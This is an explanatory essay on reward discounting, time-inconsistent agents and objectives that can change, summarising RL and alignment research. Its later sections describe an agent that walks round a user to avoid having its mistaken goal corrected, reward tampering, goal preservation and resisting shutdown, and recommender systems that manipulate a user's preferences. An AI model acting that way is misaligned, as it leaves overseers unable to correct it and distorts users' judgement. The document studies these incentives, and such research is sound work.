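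To guarantee that an optimal policy exists, Lattimore and Hutter require that, for every policy, the expected value of its remaining rewards tends to zero over time. This condition seems too weak as stated. The undiscounted version of their example has no optimal policy, yet it meets the condition, because a plan to stop after any number of steps leaves nothing to collect afterwards. A sufficient condition would be that the most any policy could earn after a given date tends to zero as the date gets later.

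Endless waiting also occurs in *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a technical note, though for a different reason. In the usual version of the paradox, each agent in an endless line gets a utility of 1 if it or any later agent presses a button. An agent presses only if it can't prove that a later one will. Since each agent trusts the reasoning of the next, it concludes that a later agent will press the button, so no agent ever does.

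The note is about logic rather than growing rewards. It presents a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an infinite series of theories, each of which includes ordinary arithmetic and proves that the next theory is sound. Such theories can't be true of the ordinary numbers alone. Roughly, they may imply that somebody presses the button at some step, but not at step 0, 1, 2 or any other step anyone could count to.

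In the button case, optimal plans exist because pressing at any time earns the full 1, but the agents fail because each relies on the next to press it. The timber owner has no optimal plan. Both problems arise only when the future is unlimited. A last agent would have nobody left to rely on, and a last year would give the owner a deadline for cutting.

### Alternatives to choosing a discount factor

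One alternative to discounting is to maximise the average reward per step over an endless future. This average is finite if the rewards are bounded, needs no γ, and works well for tasks that repeat. Suppose the owner can replant at a cost of 1 after each harvest, and each new stand grows as the first one did. Cutting every n years then earns an average of (1.05ⁿ − 1)/n a year, for n up to 30. A thirty-year cycle is best, earning about 0.11 a year, compared with about 0.06 for a ten-year cycle.

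If the owner can cut only once, every plan, including never cutting, has an average of zero. Anything that happens a limited number of times has no effect on the average, however important it is. Dewanto and Gallagher favour the average for problems in which every state keeps recurring under any policy. Many long-run goals concern events that don't recur, such as a patient's recovery or the loss of a species.

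Blackwell optimality distinguishes these plans. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every γ from some critical value up to but not including 1. With the original timber, waiting until year 30 is best for every γ above 0.952, so that plan is Blackwell optimal. Such a policy always exists if there are finitely many states and actions. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves the stronger result that there is a threshold for γ above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal.

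A designer who knew the threshold could therefore use ordinary discounting and still get the patient policy. However, Dewanto and Gallagher say that the threshold is difficult to determine even when the designer knows exactly how the environment works, and it differs from one version of a task to another. Blackwell optimality also uses delay only to break ties between plans that are otherwise equally good. A Blackwell-optimal policy would give up a reward of 1 today for 0.001 a year forever, even if the yearly rewards began in a thousand years.

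The designer could also set a fixed end date and count every reward equally until then and nothing afterwards. If the owner retires in year 25, the optimiser cuts the timber that year and gets 3.39. Lattimore and Hutter note that a fixed end date, unlike a horizon that always extends the same distance ahead, gives no reason to revise the plan later. They also note that the designer has to know the date in advance. Behaviour may also change as the end approaches. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of basketball, where a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds. Similarly, a forester who counts nothing after year 25 has no reason to protect the soil in year 24.

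### When is a fixed discount factor justified?

Pitis asks whether a rational person's preferences have to fit a fixed γ at all. He starts from four standard conditions on choices between gambles and adds three about time:

- Actions that could never happen under a policy don't affect how good the policy is.
- What the agent prefers for the steps after an action is the same just before the action and just after it.
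- Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as following the first policy forever, as n grows.

The undiscounted timber breaks the last of these. Waiting n years and then cutting never becomes as bad as waiting forever.

Pitis derives from these conditions a formula like that of Bowling and colleagues, except that the factor multiplying future utility can exceed 1 on some steps, as long as the weight on future utility still shrinks in the long run. The factor can be a fixed γ at every step, but the conditions also allow many preferences that no fixed γ can represent.

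Pitis gives the example of someone who walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. He assigns utilities of 100, 0 and 50 to staying on the low, middle and high paths, and further utilities to routes that change paths. Rewards that fit the best routes put two of the other options in the wrong order, whatever the value of the discount factor γ. The conflict disappears if the discount factor can differ between paths.

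A fixed γ can still be enough to find the best policy. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, some reward function makes the right policy optimal and gives it the right value. That function's reward for an action is the best utility available after taking it, minus γ times the best utility expected from the next state.

Suppose the timber owner has to cut by year 30 and doesn't mind waiting, but the optimiser uses γ = 0.90. With the ordinary reward, it would cut at once. Pitis's formula adds a reward of about 0.43 (4.32 − 0.9 × 4.32) for each year of waiting. Waiting until year 30 is then worth 4.32 to the optimiser, compared with 1 for cutting at once.

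This repair has two weaknesses. To calculate the 0.43, the designer must already know that the best plan yields 4.32. The scores of worse plans can also be badly wrong. Cutting in year 10 gives the owner 1.63 but scores about 3.38, so a mistake that loses 62% of the timber lowers the score by only 22%. Without the deadline, the optimiser could collect 0.43 a year forever and never cut, for the same total of 4.32. This is similar to the failure in which an agent keeps earning a reward for an intermediate step.

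A fixed γ is therefore easiest to justify when the reward was designed for that γ and the optimiser will find the exact optimum. Pitis's result gives less support for using a fixed γ with an ordinary optimiser that doesn't reach the optimum, or as a model of what people want.

### Where is the horizon in language-model training?

Pitis notes that researchers have traditionally used a fixed γ below 1 for tasks that continue indefinitely and a γ of 1 for tasks that end. Language-model training mostly involves tasks that end. The model receives a prompt, produces a reply or a series of actions, and gets a score, and then the episode ends.

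OpenAI reported in 2022 that it trained InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, without a discount and in episodes that ended after one reply. The method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, published in 2025, also has no discount factor in its basic form. It generates several answers to the same problem, compares each answer's score with the group's average, and gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same credit. Companies disclose much less about how they train their newest models, which may use different settings.

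Discounting by the token can cause practical problems for a reasoning model, which might write 10,000 tokens before it gives an answer. With a γ of 0.999 per token, a reward at the end would be worth only about 0.0045% of its full value when measured from the first token. Discounting would also favour short answers over equally correct long ones.

Within an episode, these methods give later rewards the same weight as earlier ones, but they give no weight to anything after the episode ends. Dewanto and Gallagher describe the usual way to model this, which is to add a final state that the agent never leaves and that always has a reward of 0. A longer episode, such as several hours of work by a coding agent, moves the cutoff later but doesn't remove it.

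For the student's assistant, the end date is the end of the conversation, so whether she can run her analysis in spring doesn't affect the score. A coding agent rewarded when the tests pass has no incentive from that reward to make the code easy to maintain next month. Some researchers think a short horizon could make systems safer, but it poorly suits someone whose goal lies beyond it. The trained model may still pursue later outcomes, since training may have taught it some other goal.

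The company could extend the horizon without longer episodes by adding to the final score an estimate of how much the conversation will help the student later. The assistant would receive this estimate only once, so it couldn't get stuck collecting it at every step, as the agent in the three-state example did. If the estimate were exact, the score for one conversation would equal its full long-run return. But somebody has to make the estimate, and the assistant will learn to raise it whether or not the student does better in spring. To find out whether she did, the company would have to ask her then.

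## When does an optimiser abandon its own earlier plan?

An objective can count later outcomes and still fail to serve its intended goal, because the optimiser may drop a good plan when the time comes to carry it out. An agent is time-inconsistent if it now prefers one plan for a future moment but will prefer another when that moment comes, despite learning nothing new. A timber owner who cuts early because the price has jumped isn't time-inconsistent, since the owner is responding to new information. In a standard example from Lattimore and Hutter, many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would take $100 that day over $110 the next.

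### Which ways of discounting are consistent?

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that if a reward's weight depends only on how far away it is, a fixed discount factor γ is the only consistent choice. With a fixed γ, one extra step of delay removes the same fraction of a reward's weight however far away the reward is. Under any other rule, that fraction depends on the distance, so for some pairs of rewards the agent's preference reverses as the rewards get closer.

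Lattimore and Hutter also let the weights depend on the agent's age. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent, at time k, gives to a reward at time t. The agent is consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, some positive constant α(k) satisfies

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

An agent keeps its earlier ranking of plans if the weights it gives to rewards at different times all change by the same factor, because the value of every plan then changes by that factor too. Lattimore and Hutter show that a consistent agent's weights must change in this way. They consider an agent choosing between rewards at two different times, with the sizes of the rewards set so that it is indifferent at the start. A consistent agent must still be indifferent later, so the two weights must keep their original ratio. This holds for every pair of times, so all the weights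 must change by the same factor.

A consistent agent therefore doesn't need a fixed γ. It could give a reward at date t the weight 1/t², whatever the current date. At date 10, the next step's reward counts 83% as much as the present one, and at date 100 it counts 98% as much. The agent grows more patient over time, as it planned to from the beginning.

Small departures from the condition do little harm. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that by step t the original plan has at most ε left to collect. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss from later changes of plan, measured by the original weights, is at most

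D(1, t) + [D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t−1, t)] + ε.

Here D(j, k) is the sum of the differences between the weights used at times j and k, over all rewards from the later time onwards. If the original plan collects everything within 100 steps and the weights shift by a total of 0.001 at each step, the loss is at most about 0.2. Rounding errors in γ are therefore harmless. But Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which the loss almost reaches the bound, so many small shifts can add up over a long task.

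### How a plan fails on the day

An agent that always looks the same short distance ahead violates the condition badly. In the earlier example, stopping gives a reward of 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. Suppose an agent counts only the rewards of the current step and the next one. At the first step it plans to wait and collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step it also counts the 3/4 available at the third, so it decides to wait again. Each plan is good, but the agent always abandons it one step later and so never collects anything.

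Lattimore and Hutter point out that game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, which is the same kind of discounting. Serious trouble seems rare in practice, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting.

Hyperbolic discounting causes a less extreme failure. It gives a reward n years away the weight 1/(1 + κn), where κ sets how steeply the weight falls. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites a large body of evidence that people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount roughly this way.

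Suppose the timber owner has a κ of 0.2. The stand is worth 1 in year 0 and 4.32 in year 30, as before, but the owner can now make the plan in advance.

| When the owner compares the options | Cutting in year 0 | Waiting until year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years before year 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 4.32/11 = 0.39 |
| 4 years before | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| In year 0 | 1 | 4.32/7 = 0.62 |

Twenty years before year 0, the owner's best plan is to wait until year 30 to cut the timber. About four years before year 0, the owner's preference switches to cutting in year 0, and the owner does so when that year arrives. Seen from twenty years ahead, delaying the cut from year 0 to year 1 lowers the weight by 3.8%, which is less than the timber's 5% growth. In year 0, the same delay lowers it by 17%. An owner with a γ of 0.96 would have preferred waiting at every date, by the same ratio of 1.27 to 1.

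### What can an inconsistent agent do about it?

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. A reward n steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + n). At the start, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

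| Response | What the person does | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Make a new plan at every step (naive) | Joins, then goes home | −1 |
| Commit to the first plan | Joins and exercises | 1 |
| Plan around one's later choices (sophisticated) | Never joins | 0 |

With a fixed γ all three responses lead to the same behaviour. Otherwise each has a cost.

Naive replanning is simple, but the agent pays for preparations it never uses. In the example with the growing reward, it gives up everything.

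Commitment gives the best result by the original weights, but something has to hold the agent to its plan. Twenty years ahead, the timber owner would give up almost half of the year-30 timber for a contract that forbids cutting early. In year 0, the owner would give up as much as 38% of the standing timber to be released from it. The contract is therefore worth buying only if nobody will later sell the owner a release.

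Lesmana and Pun (*A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, 2021) add that events may not go as the planner expected, especially over a long horizon, so they prefer that an agent acting for a person remain able to re-evaluate its plan. A policy can already specify a response to every event in the planner's model, so their objection to a fixed plan matters most for events the model leaves out.

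A sophisticated agent treats its later selves as other players in a game. It works out what the last self will do, then what the one before will do given that, and so on back to the present. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which no self can do better by changing only its own action. In the gym example, the person avoids wasting the membership fee but still doesn't exercise.

There may also be several equilibria. When the two-step agent faces the growing reward, its selves could settle on stopping at odd steps or at even steps. If they stop at odd steps, the first self takes 1/2 because the second would not stop. If they stop at even steps, the first self waits because the second will take 2/3. Both rules are stable, and Lattimore and Hutter find it unclear how the selves would choose between such rules in general.

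An equilibrium can include an action that no self would take if all the others shared its preferences. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with an impatient first self (discount factor γ = 0.1) and patient later selves (γ = 0.8). The first self would stay where it is if all the selves were impatient, and would move to a second state if all were patient. Since its patient successors would go to that state, which gives no reward at first, the first self takes a third route.

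Finding such plans can be very hard. Gan and colleagues prove that, when γ varies over time, no algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether an equilibrium starts with a given action. When γ is fixed, standard methods find an optimal policy in polynomial time. These methods rely on Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal when the agent reaches it, which is false by definition under time-inconsistency.

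### Can uncertainty produce hyperbolic discounting?

Hyperbolic discounting may look like a plain mistake, but a reasonable belief can produce the same weights. A fixed γ suits an agent that knows its constant risk of being cut off at each step. Fedus and colleagues set out a 1998 argument by Peter Sozou about an agent that is unsure of the risk. If the hazard rate, meaning the risk per unit of time, is a constant λ, the chance of surviving until time t is e^(−λt). Suppose the agent's belief about λ follows an exponential distribution with a mean of κ. The average chance of survival is then

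∫₀^∞ (1/κ) e^(−λ/κ) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + κt).

A simpler case shows why the decline slows. Suppose the yearly risk of fire is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. The owner expects the stand's chance of survival to fall by 10.5% in the first year but by only 1.3% between years 20 and 21, because a stand that has lasted twenty years almost certainly faces the lower risk.

Fedus and colleagues illustrate this with a stranger who offers a choice between $1 million now and $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would doubt the promise and take the $1 million now, yet prefer $1.1 million in 366 days to $1 million in 365. If the stranger hasn't broken the promise after a year, one more day adds little risk.

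This explains the shape of the weights, but not why anyone would abandon a plan. An owner whose timber has survived for twenty years has learned that the risk is probably low. To account for this, the owner divides every remaining weight by the same number, the chance that the timber would survive this long, and so meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition.

In the timber example, the weight on a reward n years after year 0 becomes 5/(5 + 0.2n), which equals 1/(1 + 0.04n). Waiting until year 30 is now worth 1.96, compared with 1 for cutting at once, so the owner keeps to the plan. The owner would abandon it only by resetting κ to 0.2 in year 0, which would ignore the evidence from twenty years without a fire. Someone who makes different choices about near and distant rewards on a single day therefore isn't necessarily time-inconsistent. Testing for inconsistency requires asking them again when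 the distant date arrives.

### What happened in simulations?

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested several discount functions on AIμ, which is related to the theoretical agent AIXI but knows its environment exactly. At each step the agent could take 4 points or work towards a reward of 1,000 points, which took six steps to reach and gave no points before then. Over 200 steps, always working towards the large reward earned 33,000 points, while always taking the small one earned 792.

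With a fixed discount factor γ, the agent never departed from the plan it had made one step earlier. With hyperbolic discounting, Lamont and colleagues tried values of κ from 1 to 3, and the agent departed from its earlier plan only at 1.8, where it did so at all 200 steps. At each step it took 4 points and planned to start on the large reward at the next step, so it never started on the large reward.

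The experiment clearly illustrates procrastination, but its results don't match the formula as printed. With κ at 1.8, the formula gives a value of 100 for starting at once and about 89 for taking 4 points first, so the agent should have started at once. Lamont and colleagues also report that the agent became far-sighted at higher values of κ, although a higher κ should make it less patient. The agent estimated values by sampling possible futures, so search errors may be partly responsible. The experiment is better evidence that an agent can postpone a task endlessly than of the conditions under which it will do so.

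Lamont and colleagues also tested power discounting, in which the weight depends on the date, as in the 1/t² example. The agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then began to collect the large one increasingly often, and finally pursued only the large one. It earned 15,412 points. They detected no inconsistent actions, as the theory predicts for an agent whose patience grows with the date.

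A 2026 comparison examines agents that learn from experience. Fedus and colleagues had earlier built such an agent using the fact that a hyperbolic weight is an average of exponential ones. The agent learns the value of each action under several discount factors and combines the results. Because it combines them in the same way at every step, however much time has passed, it is a naive replanner.

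Moghimi and colleagues correct this by multiplying the weight on each discount factor γ by γᵗ after t steps. Larger discount factors then count for more as time passes, and the agent keeps maximising the objective it had at the start. They call the method time-consistent, but it is a form of commitment, because the agent would choose differently if it restarted its hyperbolic discounting later.

On 50 Atari games, the corrected agent did better than the naive one in 39, with a median improvement of about 18%. Part of this gain came from the corrected agent knowing the time step. When Moghimi and colleagues gave the naive agent the time step too, the corrected agent did better in 33 games and the median improvement fell to 8%. They used only three random seeds per game and trained for a fifth of the usual number of frames.

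The comparison also measures the rewards earned in the games rather than the hyperbolic objective the agents were maximising. The corrected agent grows more patient during a game, which may help its score for reasons unrelated to consistency. It still did better in 36 games than an agent that always used the largest discount factor, so patience alone probably doesn't explain the result. But that agent had no access to the time step, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

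### When other people anticipate the plan

An agent can be time-inconsistent without discounting. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one example, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams there. Once the houses exist, building the dams is the best policy, and people build the houses because they foresee this.

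Their best-known case concerns inflation. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one percentage point. A central bank wants to minimise the square of unemployment plus the square of inflation.

| Situation | Inflation | Unemployment | Bank's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People expect 0%, and the bank keeps to 0% | 0% | 5% | 25 |
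| People expect 0%, and the bank then does what is best | 2.5% | 2.5% | 12.5 |
| People anticipate what the bank will do | 5% | 5% | 50 |

If people believe a central bank's promise of zero inflation, the bank does better by breaking it. People who understand this expect inflation of 5%, the rate at which the bank has no reason to surprise them with more. The bank's loss is then twice what it would be if it could bind itself to zero inflation.

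A fixed γ wouldn't help, because the problem comes from expectations. The bank's promise of zero inflation can influence people's expectations only before they form them. After that, the bank no longer has that reason to keep the promise. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem doesn't cover this case, because their environment responds to what the agent has done, not to what others predict it will do.

The argument is closely related to the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated from past data depends on the policy people expected at the time, so it may not hold under a new policy. A bank that had seen surprise inflation lower unemployment might try to repeat the effect every year, but it would get the inflation without the jobs. Goodhart had noticed a similar breakdown in measures of money. A better model would fix the error Lucas described. In Kydland and Prescott's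 case, the bank already understands exactly how people form expectations and still can't carry out its best plan, so it needs a way to commit itself to that plan.

The student's assistant could face the same difficulty. It might tell her that it won't solve a problem until she has tried it. But if she comes back an hour before the deadline without having tried, solving the problem may be the most helpful thing left to do, and if she can predict that, she has less reason to try.

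### Why is it hard to learn goals from inconsistent people?

Designers often fit an objective to people's choices, and most methods for doing this assume that people choose what is best for them apart from random mistakes. But inconsistent people make systematic mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict that person's behaviour well and still get their values wrong.

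Evans and colleagues built a method that infers a person's preferences and discounting together. In their simulated town, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route to the café. If Alice did not foresee it, her path suggests that she values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

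The method can therefore infer that a person prefers the option they chose less often. When one person chose doughnuts twice and the café once, it gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model without time-inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. In an experiment with 120 people, participants who watched journeys like Alice's and Beth's also rated explanations based on temptation highest. This shows that the method's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but people's explanations could be wrong too.

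Skalse and Abate prove that no method of this kind can be fully reliable, even with unlimited data. They assume the learner knows how the environment works, how the person discounts, and how random the person's choices are. In almost any environment whose episodes end, several reward functions still produce exactly the same behaviour but imply different actions for a patient agent.

In the gym example, suppose a naive person's choices are slightly random, so that we can infer from their frequencies how much better one action seems to the person than another. At the start, joining seems better than going home by 1 point. After joining, exercising seems worse than going home by 1 point. The original rewards of −1 for joining, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefit explain this, but so do rewards of 1 for joining, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefit, which describe someone who likes owning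 a membership and gets nothing from exercise. Without discounting, the best plan under the original rewards is to join and exercise, for a total of 13, while the best plan under the other rewards is to join and go home.

The theorem also applies when the person discounts with a fixed γ and the designer wants the best policy for a different γ, so time-inconsistency isn't the only cause of the problem. The theorem only covers behaviour in a single environment. A designer who could vary how soon the benefit of exercise arrives could tell these two people apart.

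Even a complete description of how someone discounts future rewards wouldn't show which of their preferences an optimiser should serve. Evans and colleagues take a person's preference to be the utility before discounting, which favours the plan made in advance. That seems right for a smoker who wants to quit, but a person may also underestimate, when making a plan, how unpleasant it will be. A student who asks for hard problems on Monday may ask for easy ones on Friday, and collecting more answers on both days would measure the disagreement more precisely without showing which request the optimiser should follow.

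## What happens when the objective itself can change?

An agent can also drop a plan because its objective has changed. Developers retrain models, users correct them, and a capable agent might be able to alter its own reward function. How the agent responds to such a change depends on which function it uses to judge future outcomes.

### Which function judges the future?

Suppose that at step k an agent plans ahead to step m. Write Sₜ for the state at step t and Θₜ for the reward function in force then. A standard reinforcement learner maximises the expected value of

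R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ).

Each future state gets its score from the function in force at that time. The agent can therefore raise the total by bringing about better states or by changing the function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ),

in which the present function scores every future state. They call this current-RF optimisation (RF stands for reward function) and credit the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite their own code. An assistant that maximised the first sum might gain by persuading its company to adopt a more generous rating scale. Under the second sum, the new scale would add nothing to its total.

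The second sum doesn't specify how the agent predicts its own behaviour. If its utility function changes, it will act on the new one from then on. It can account for this when planning, like the sophisticated agent in the gym example, or ignore it, like the naive one. Either way, it may later undo its own work, which is another case of time-inconsistency without discounting.

Everitt and colleagues compare the possibilities in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its score at each step is

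a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are a = 1 and b = −1. By mistake, the agent starts with a function that rewards rocks instead. If it steps on the user's square, the user corrects both values. Two other squares are switches that flip a or b between 1 and −1 when the agent steps on them. The user's square lies on the agent's direct route, but the agent can walk round it.

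| Agent | What it maximises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | Scores from whichever function is in force at each step | Sets a and b to 1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Anticipating agent | Scores from its present function, knowing that a new function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Change-ignoring agent | Scores from its present function, as if it will always act on it | Crosses the user's square, then collects diamonds |
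| Direct learner | Scores from the intended function, which it has to infer | Goes to the user to learn what to collect, then collects diamonds |

### Why would an agent resist correction?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the anticipating agent will deliver either a rock or a diamond, which will then count towards its score for 20 steps if it takes the direct route or 18 if it walks round the user. If it crosses the user's square, the user will correct its utility function and it will go on to deliver a diamond, worth −20 under its present function. If it walks round, it will deliver a rock, worth 18, so it avoids the user and the correction.

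The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system still pursue it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes goal preservation as a common candidate for a convergent instrumental goal, meaning one that helps with a very wide range of other goals. Everitt and colleagues make the argument precise by setting out what it requires. The agent has to judge the future by its present function and foresee how a different function would change its actions. The function also has to be:

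- private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions;
- state-based, meaning that it scores the state of the world and not which function the agent has at the time;
- uninformative, meaning that it gives the agent no information about how the world will change.

If all of this holds, the only reason the agent can have to influence its future function is to preserve it.

These conditions can realistically fail. A function isn't private if other agents can inspect it and respond. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it will always honour contracts, which makes others more willing to deal with it. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a more powerful AI kidnaps one that maximises paperclips and orders it to adopt a different goal. Obeying might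 then be the captive's best way to get paperclips. If the function is informative, an agent might alter it to see how the user reacts.

An earlier paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. Such an agent won't swap its goal for an easier one. In the grid, though, the same two properties lead the agent to protect a mistaken goal from the person trying to correct it, so they are reassuring only if the original goal was right.

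*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, on the grounds that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. This may be right about rationality, but it gives little reassurance about an agent built to maximise the second sum, because that agent decides whether to cross the user's square while it still has the function that rewards rocks, and crossing scores 38 points lower under that function.

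*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a more practical doubt about the related argument that AI systems will resist shutdown. Even if staying on helps with one of an agent's goals, it may not help with all of them taken together. Similarly, an agent that wanted rocks but cared more about not evading its user would accept correction. Goal preservation is therefore easiest to predict for an agent with a single simple goal, which a system trained on many kinds of feedback may not have.

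### What do the other designs give up?

The change-ignoring agent compares the same two routes but assumes that it will deliver a rock either way, so it scores the direct route at 20 and the detour at 18. It takes the direct route across the user's square, where the user corrects its function, and it then delivers a diamond. The agent never uses the future function in its calculation, so it has no reason to protect that function or tamper with it. This result requires the function to be private and state-based, but does not require it to be uninformative.

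However, this agent also has no reason to seek correction. In the grid, it meets the user only because the user stands on the shortest route. If the user stood elsewhere, it might push rocks for the whole episode. It would also step on a switch as readily as on the user's square, so an accident could change its goal. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

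The agent that ignores changes to its objective also plans badly for them. It might push several rocks into the goal area and then have to remove them to make room for diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some ordinary algorithms already behave in one of these ways. Variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent goes on to take, may naturally anticipate changes, while Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action at every later step, may naturally ignore them.

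The direct learner treats a correction as evidence about what the user wants. If it thinks rocks and diamonds are equally likely to be the intended goal, delivering either without asking has an expected score of 0. Asking first scores 20, because the user is on the way. If asking instead takes two extra steps and lowers the score to 18, the learner's choice depends on the probability p that it assigns to its best guess. Acting on that guess has an expected score of 20 × (2p − 1), so the learner asks only if p is below 95%. A learner that is 99% sure of a wrong guess will therefore deliver the wrong item without asking and never discover its mistake.

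Even if the learner does ask, what it learns depends on how the designer programmed it to interpret the answer. It never observes the intended reward, so experience can't show it whether that interpretation is right. If it judges a correction uninformative, it will ignore the correction. And because it values information, it might get it in ways people would hate, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

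Another design evaluates the agent's actions with the utility function that would have been in force if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent then gains nothing by manipulating the user, because the manipulation wouldn't have happened under the safe policy. However, the agent may also ignore a genuine correction if the user wouldn't have made it under that policy.

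Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the designs, so that an agent learns the intended function but ignores possible changes to its learning process. If the learning goes wrong, people can replace that process without the agent resisting. This seems the most promising of the options, but it still relies on people to notice the error. The analysis also assumes a single intended task that never changes.

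### What if the user's preferences change?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that a person has a single, fixed reward function. Their model has a family of reward functions, written R_θ, where θ (theta) is the person's cognitive state. This state includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge an action. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every version of the person that could arise.

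In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His scores for the two actions are:

| The AI's action | Bob in his natural state | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Shows conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

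A recommendation system that learns from clicks adds up Bob's reactions as they occur. Suppose he starts in his natural state. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories both times scores −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the highest-scoring policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the start.

A stronger objection would only delay this. If Bob's natural score for being shown conspiracy theories were −1,000, influencing him would become the best policy at a horizon of 13 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for problems with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. Influence is optimal over a long enough horizon if the person's long-run average score after the change can be higher than any average possible without it.

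When people rate a language model's replies for training, they usually do so after reading them. Carroll and colleagues think this is closest to letting the final version of the person score everything. By that measure, showing Bob conspiracy theories three times scores 300 and doing nothing scores 30. Even over a single step, influencing Bob scores 100 and doing nothing scores 10, because he gives the score after he has been influenced. The researchers suggest that flattery and deception by language models may partly reflect this incentive.

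A company might instead learn a person's preferences once and then optimise for them over a long interaction. This works like current-RF optimisation, except that the reward function is the person's initial judgement. The system leaves Bob alone if he starts in his natural state, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one and draws him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining on new feedback may not help, because Bob will say he wants to see conspiracy theories while he is a conspiracy theorist.

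The training methods match these objectives only approximately, and Bob's scores are invented. The example shows that an objective can reward influence. Experiments on training with user feedback are needed to test whether training finds a policy that exerts such influence in practice.

### How do eight notions of alignment compare?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose judgement counts. The table shows which actions are optimal under each objective over three steps if Bob starts in his natural state.

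| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What the AI does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's at each step | Influences him | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final | Bob's at the end | Influences him | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Initial | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Can lock preferences in |
| Natural shifts | Bob's as it would have developed without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him improve on that development |
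| Constrained real-time | Bob's at each step, if the AI doesn't alter how he develops | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Bob's now, about one step | Leaves him alone | Can reward influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged | That of one chosen version of Bob | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | That of every version of Bob | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

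The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This avoids choosing between versions, but Bob's two versions disagree so strongly that it allows only inaction.

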